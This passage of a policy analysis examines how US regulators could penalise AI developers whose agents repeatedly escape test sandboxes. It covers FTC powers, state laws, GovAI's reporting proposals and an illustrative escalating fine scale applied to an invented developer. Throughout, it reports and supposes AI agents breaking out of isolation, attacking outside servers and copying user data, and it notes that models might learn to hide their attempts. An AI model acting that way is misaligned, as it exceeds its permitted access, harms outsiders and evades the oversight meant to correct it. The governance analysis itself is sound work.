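The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. Instead, it seeks an order, often by settlement, that prohibits the practice and may require outside assessments for as long as 20 years. If the company then repeats the practice or otherwise breaks the order, it can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

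The best-known example is Facebook, whose 2012 settlement with the FTC over broken privacy promises included no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order. An FTC order solves several of the problems with the state AI laws because it records the first failure, describes what the company must do differently and does not cap total penalties for later violations.

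The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The agency plans to ask METR for information. The FTC has not announced which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception, unfairness or both.

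To prove deception, the FTC would have to show a statement or omission that matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that told customers its agents run in isolated environments could be vulnerable if it had no good evidence for the claim when it made it. A false statement in a test prompt, such as Anthropic's assurance to its models that they had no internet access, is not a claim made to consumers.

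Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Most of the 2026 break-ins harmed companies and government agencies, which makes consumer injury harder to show. In one exception, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25, its agents sent internal data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training, but they presumably did not expect strangers to be able to see it.

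State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer laws, and only they can enforce the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Subpoenaed documents could show what managers knew after each warning, which the mandatory incident reports do not show.

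Criminal law is less promising. The main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta point out that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which voluntarily commits them to four layers of controls and audits. On December 3, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply.

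Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it owes no fine, however often it does. Its main value for judging repeated incidents is that auditors could examine the many events that no law requires companies to report. That will depend on whether auditors can see records of past incidents, test the promised fixes and return to check them again. The FTC might also be able to bring a deception case against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored its auditors.

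Congress has not passed a law of its own. A bipartisan group of House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill, whose full name includes independent evaluation and reporting, was still pending in early December.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, the research organization GovAI published seven proposals for improving incident reporting. The table pairs each proposal with a gap that the year's incidents exposed.

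| Recommendation | Gap exposed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | State laws mostly cover only incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic damage |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models happened during tests or training |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards |
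| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions to its developer | Hugging Face announced its breach five days before the public learned whose agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic discovered a January break-in in August because it still had the transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports | OpenAI did not tell the public about the German wiki until outsiders did |
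| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic's and Meta's tests had the same problem at the same contractor |

Near-miss reporting would do the most to give regulators an early record, but its effect depends on how "near miss" is defined. The Hugging Face breach did real harm, so it was not a near miss in the ordinary sense. A new rule would have to cover events that could have become critical safety incidents, even if they did some lesser harm.

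A regulator that received every episode might overlook the few that matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were reviewing tens of thousands in September. Gomez and colleagues would count an event as a near miss only if an incident was narrowly averted and the event revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries. That definition could limit what gets reported, but developers would still have to judge which events qualify, and a company with weak controls is likely to judge badly. Wei and Heim examine voluntary reporting alongside mandatory thresholds, and voluntary reports could cover some of the events that fall below the thresholds.

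Under the New York and Illinois laws, reporting an incident does not by itself lead to a fine, but failing to report one does. The risk for a candid company is that its report will reveal that it broke its own framework or made a misleading statement earlier, leading to a fine or a consumer protection case. A safe harbor would have to cover at least some of those consequences to change a lawyer's advice.

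The objection to a safe harbor is that companies could report a failure, receive immunity and leave the problem unfixed, as Southwest did when it kept flying planes after disclosing that they had not been inspected. GovAI proposes only a pilot program, which seems sensible because little is known about how AI developers would respond. Immunity could also depend on the company making the fix it promised, which would link the safe harbor to GovAI's last recommendation.

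Regulators would address repeated incidents most directly by requiring developers to file plans for fixing failures and checking that they carry out those plans. After a second incident, a regulator could compare what happened with the developer's dated plan. It would not need to prove that the first incident broke any law.

This would be demanding work because a regulator would need staff who can tell whether a change to a model's training or test environment is likely to work, and developers themselves often don't know. A plan could become outdated within weeks as the company learns more, so the rule would have to let developers revise it and explain why. Detailed plans could also help attackers if leaked. Illinois's audit rules address a similar problem by letting a developer restrict what auditors copy and require them to read sensitive material on its premises.

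## A worked scale of enforcement for AI developers

New York and Illinois will allow higher fines for later violations, but their laws include little else to address a developer that keeps failing in the same way. A legislature writing a fuller scale of penalties would have to decide what raises a penalty and by how much, whose history counts and for how long, what earns credit, and how a company returns to normal. The scale below is an illustration with invented amounts and time limits, and no regulator has proposed it.

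### What counts, and against whom

A regulator could move a developer up a step after any incident, after a harmful one, after a breach of a legal duty, or only when the same control fails again. Counting every incident is simple but penalizes developers that search their records for incidents. Counting only harmful incidents makes enforcement depend too much on luck. Counting breaches of duty, as New York does, gives a late document the same weight as a failed sandbox. Counting repeated failures of one control comes closest to measuring whether a company learns, but someone has to establish which control failed.

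*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (July 2026) points out that no system of governance can prevent every failure, so regulators find it hard to justify harsh penalties for isolated ones. A second failure of the same control is not isolated, so the illustrative scale starts with a low fine when a failure harms an outsider, and the fine rises only if the same control fails again.

Failures could be recorded by model, by control or by company. A model's record would end when the developer replaced the model, often within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models, which is consistent with recording failures by company. But if every failure counts, a large company will become a repeat offender because of its size alone, as Posner warned. In the illustrative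 scale, failures are recorded by company, but enforcement moves to the next step only when the same control fails again.

A company might try to escape its record of failures by using a subsidiary or renaming a model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, an emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs. Legislators could apply similar wording to such records.

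Contractors create another gap. Under the penalty section of New York's law, published in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The illustrative scale treats a control that a developer delegates to a contractor as the developer's own.

### How long, and how steep

OSHA's five-year lookback would span many generations of AI models, but a very short period might end before anyone discovered the failure. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. The illustrative scale uses three years, starting when the developer learns of a failure. A failure counts before any final ruling, because mine operators showed that appeals can keep violations off a record. If the developer later wins its appeal, the regulator refunds the increase.

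Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty to the two-step penalty New York adopted, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A flat fine is predictable and gives companies no reason to argue about whether a second failure repeats the first. But *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that fixed fines are hard to calibrate for AI developers. It discusses fines based on turnover, which often increase for repeated or particularly severe violations, though it prefers court orders as the main means of enforcement.

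Fines can also increase the longer a violation lasts. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately, but it has no higher maximum for repeat violations. US law on hazardous releases combines daily fines with a higher maximum for repeat violations, allowing up to $75,000 for each day of a second or later violation, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Daily fines put pressure on a company to end an ongoing violation, but they have little effect on brief violations that keep recurring.

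The FRONTIER Act would also override closely related state laws, including those of New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If Congress passed it in this form, those two states' higher fines for later violations would probably no longer apply.

### Credit, and the way back

When US regulators fine a pipeline company, they must consider its earlier violations and whether it disclosed and corrected the problem before they found it, according to the statute on CustomsMobile. A stronger form of credit for disclosure is to leave the reported event off the record. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would bar penalties against a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but complying with the rules would not make a company immune from liability.

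*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes another option: a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in a reporting system in good faith. The refunds would reward reporting steadily, not just after something goes wrong, but only if the sum is large enough for the company to care about.

Under the illustrative scale, a developer that reports a near miss within 72 hours pays nothing, and the event does not count as a step. In return, the developer files a dated plan for fixing the weakness, similar to what GovAI recommends. It loses this exemption if it misses a date in the plan or hides part of what happened.

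Restrictions on a company end as soon as an independent tester confirms that its fix works, which gives the company a reason to act quickly. The incident stays on the company's record for three years regardless, so another failure in that time still brings a heavier penalty.

The regulator also needs deadlines. Each emergency order under the FRONTIER Act must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce has 14 days to decide an application to lift it. Without such a limit, a company could do everything required and still wait months. A drop in incident reports should not be enough to end a restriction, because the model may only have learned to hide its attempts, as *Congress moves at tech pace* warns.

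### Four events in 18 months

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. It runs hacking tests in sandboxes that are supposed to have no internet connection.

- **January, near miss.** An agent finds an open connection and tries to log in to a stranger's server, but the password it uses has expired. Larkfield reports this within 72 hours and files a plan to have engineers check every test machine by September.
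- **July, harm to an outsider.** An agent on a machine that nobody has checked yet deletes a shipping company's orders. In August, Larkfield announces that engineers now check every machine before each test.
- **The next January, recurrence after a claimed fix.** An agent escapes from a contractor's machine and copies a shop's customer files. An independent investigator finds that the checks covered only Larkfield's own machines, and recommends a software lock that stops any test from starting on an unchecked machine. Larkfield installs it.
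- **June, recurrence after an independent finding.** A manager overrides the lock to meet a release date. An agent escapes and takes employees' bank details from a payroll company.

Larkfield gets credit for reporting the near miss under all four schedules below. The flat fine is $1 million. The two-step fine follows New York's maximums, $1 million and then $3 million. Under the tenfold schedule, each fine is ten times the previous one. The revenue-based fine is 0.1% of annual revenue for the first harmful failure, 1% for the first repeat and 3% for any later one. Amounts are in millions of dollars, followed by the share of annual revenue.

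| Event | Flat | Two-step | Tenfold | Revenue-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported near miss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm to an outsider | 1 (0.01%) | 1 (0.01%) | 1 (0.01%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Recurrence after a claimed fix | 1 (0.01%) | 3 (0.03%) | 10 (0.1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Recurrence after an independent finding | 1 (0.01%) | 3 (0.03%) | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) |
| Total | 3 (0.03%) | 7 (0.07%) | 111 (1.11%) | 410 (4.1%) |

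The flat fines equal less than three hours of Larkfield's revenue, the two-step fines about six hours, the tenfold fines about four days, and the revenue-based fines about 15 days.

In the earlier example of a developer this size, a fine had to be about $67 million to remove the gain from skipping a check and releasing a model a month early. The flat and two-step fines stay far below that amount. The tenfold schedule exceeds it only at the June event, while the revenue-based one exceeds it at the first repeat. If the tenfold increase applied only once, so that every repeat cost $10 million, the fines would total $21 million.

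Fines that grow tenfold with each repeat soon need a cap. Two more repeats would bring Larkfield fines of $1 billion and then $10 billion, the second equal to a full year's revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue scales with the size of the company and has a natural upper limit.

The credit for the near miss also has a drawback. Larkfield knew about open connections for six months before an agent deleted the shipping company's orders, yet the July incident counts as a first violation under the scale. The regulator could reduce the risk of harm after a near miss by rejecting a plan that takes until September, or by stopping the tests until engineers have checked the machines.

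Daily fines would produce a different result. Suppose Larkfield had promised in its published framework to check every machine, and the contractor's machines went unchecked for about 150 days. The maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would be about $150 million. The June override broke the same promise for one day, so the maximum would be $1 million. The fine for the oversight could be 150 times the fine for the deliberate decision, even though the decision came after an independent investigator had explained the danger.

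### Steps other than fines

Fines do not show anyone whether the fix works. The illustrative scale therefore adds requirements that match what each event revealed.

| Event | Requirement | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Reported near miss | Dated plan for a fix | Larkfield completes the plan |
| Harm to an outsider | Notice to the victim, report on the root cause, and evidence that the fix works | The regulator accepts the report |
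| Recurrence after a claimed fix | Independent investigation; no hacking tests until the fix is proven | An outside tester confirms the fix on every machine |
| Recurrence after an independent finding | A monitor for at least a year; no new releases or larger training runs | The monitor and regulator confirm that managers cannot bypass the lock |

Another technical repair would not address the cause of the June event, because the lock worked until a manager switched it off. The monitor would need to examine who can authorize an override, how often people request one and who refuses those requests. Holding back releases also suits the cause, since the manager was trying to meet a release date. On the earlier figures, a three-month hold would cost Larkfield about $50 million in profit, far more than the flat or two-step fines.

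Published proposals contain parts of such a scale, but their enforcement mostly escalates with the severity of the danger, not with repetition. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But the Secretary must first find an imminent risk of a catastrophe about as large as those defined in the state laws, and Larkfield's break-ins are far less serious.

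Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill has a similar threshold for blocking a release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it may make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Neither threshold would help a regulator deal with a company that keeps having serious but smaller failures.

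The FRONTIER Act has one useful step short of an emergency order. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent assessor. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, including to check whether the developer had made recommended fixes. After each regular assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether it was adequate. If the assessor had recommended checking every machine after July, an extra assessment could have found the contractor's unchecked machines.

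ARI would require developers to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute. In ARI's fictional example, a company called Unicorn AI has a model that is better at hacking than the company's tests showed. Examiners send a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Internal use of the model stops in the meantime, as the company's framework requires. The process takes a few weeks and never becomes public. Keeping it private makes cooperation easier, but customers and board members at other companies could not learn from a repeat incident.

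*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that authorities could suspend or revoke after a material incident, or if the evidence behind them proved inaccurate. Authorities would publish each revocation so that insurers and businesses using the system could see it. A milder version could build on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. Legislators could make renewal depend on completing promised fixes, but renewal normally comes only every two years, and all four of Larkfield's events happened within 18 months.

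### Hiding the near miss, or calling each event new

Suppose Larkfield says nothing about the first January event. If nobody finds out, it pays the same fines as if it had reported the event. If the investigator later discovers the event in the logs, Larkfield loses the credit. The near miss becomes its first violation, every later event moves up a step, and the regulator recalculates the fines.

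In another version, Larkfield reports everything but describes each harmful event as new. It blames the July event on an unfinished rollout, the next January's on a contractor, and June's on one manager. If the regulator agrees, each event counts as a first violation.

| Total fines, in millions of dollars (share of annual revenue) | Flat | Two-step | Tenfold | Revenue-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
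| Reports the near miss | 3 (0.03%) | 7 (0.07%) | 111 (1.11%) | 410 (4.1%) |
| Hides it, and nobody finds out | 3 (0.03%) | 7 (0.07%) | 111 (1.11%) | 410 (4.1%) |
| Hides it, and the investigator finds out | 4 (0.04%) | 10 (0.1%) | 1,111 (11.1%) | 710 (7.1%) |
| Persuades the regulator that each event is new | 3 (0.03%) | 3 (0.03%) | 3 (0.03%) | 30 (0.3%) |

Larkfield pays no fine for reporting a near miss, but reporting has other costs, such as bad publicity and work on the plan. Suppose these come to $5 million, and the investigator has a 25% chance of discovering a hidden near miss. The expected extra fine for hiding it is $250,000 under the flat schedule and $750,000 under the two-step one, so Larkfield saves money by staying quiet. The expected extra fine is $250 million under the tenfold schedule and $75 million under the revenue-based one, so reporting is much cheaper than hiding.

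Without the credit, a reported near miss would count as a first violation, and an honest Larkfield would pay the amounts in the third row of the same table. Under the tenfold schedule, its report would cost it $1 billion. A steep scale without credit for reporting is probably worse than a flat fine.

A steep scale also gives a developer more to gain from arguing that two events differ. Winning that argument would save Larkfield $4 million under the two-step schedule but $380 million under the revenue-based one, enough to pay for years of litigation. The regulator can limit the argument by deciding before the next event what makes two events the same. Larkfield's plan from the first January says engineers will check every test machine, so a later escape would involve the same control if checking the machine, or refusing to start without a check, would have prevented it.

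Some claims that an incident is new would be correct. If the June agent had escaped from a properly checked machine through a software flaw nobody knew about, the check would not have failed. The regulator could still fine Larkfield for the harm, but the escape would count as the first failure of a different control.

### Objections to escalation

One objection is that escalation punishes the most open company. Giving credit for near misses only partly addresses this, because a developer may also be the first to discover real harm, as Anthropic was in at least two of its break-ins.

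Suppose Larkfield learns from its own logs that the shop's customer files were stolen, and there is a 25% chance that anyone else would discover the theft. Reporting it brings a $100 million fine under the revenue-based schedule. If the maximum penalty for hiding it is 3% of revenue, or $300 million, hiding it costs $75 million on average, which is less than reporting it. Halving the fine for self-reported incidents would reduce the cost of reporting to $50 million and make it the cheaper choice. The discount would have to be larger to also offset the report's effect on later fines. The revenue-based schedule as first drawn is therefore too harsh on companies that report their own harmful failures.

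Regulators could also separate learning from punishment. Wei and Heim suggest that the two goals may require separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for sharing safety information and another for public complaints that lead to audits. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. This separation is difficult for an AI developer because the same few people often know about an incident and decide which channel to use.

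Another objection is that AI capabilities grow so fast that even a careful company will have repeats. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. This is a good reason to keep the early steps low, but a weaker one against the later steps, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a developer has 20 important controls, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year if the company is well run and a 30% chance if it is badly run. The table gives the chances over three years, assuming that failures are independent.

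| Over three years | Well-run company | Badly run company |
|---|---|---|
| At least one control fails | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Some control fails in at least two of the years | 14% | 99% |
| Some control fails in all three years | 0.25% | 42% |

A single failure is almost no evidence of whether a company is well or badly run, but three failures of the same control are strong evidence that it is badly run. If stronger models doubled the well-run company's failure rate to 10%, its chance of a repeat would rise from 14% to 43%, but its chance of three failures would still be about 2%. With capabilities growing this fast, the 1% fine for a first repeat might hit too many careful companies, and a legislature could reasonably lower it. The 3% fine would still be much less likely to hit them. Developers also have some control over the pace, since they decide when to test a stronger model and can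 wait until their containment is ready.

The hardest objection to answer is that regulators cannot verify fixes. ARI says there is no healthy market yet for independent verification of AI, and wants the government to do the work at first. It accepts that officials probably could not keep examining every developer continuously as the number of companies and risks grows. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private assessors instead, and would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. ARI opposes immunity once private assessors do most of the checking, because immunity would give them less to lose from careless work.

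Whoever checks the fix also needs the power to obtain records. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act gives the government no subpoena power to investigate incidents. It contrasts the NTSB, which Congress created by law, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. Officials dissolved that board in January 2025, during an investigation.

Some fixes are easier to verify than others. An examiner could test Larkfield's lock in an afternoon by trying to start tests on unchecked machines, including the contractor's, and could read a log of every override. Nobody can yet show with similar confidence that a model has lost its tendency to attack outside systems. In that case, the regulator could instead require the developer to keep the model isolated, and check that it does. Such a restriction could last for years while researchers argued about the model. One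 safeguard would be to adopt the FRONTIER Act's rule for final emergency orders, which lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.
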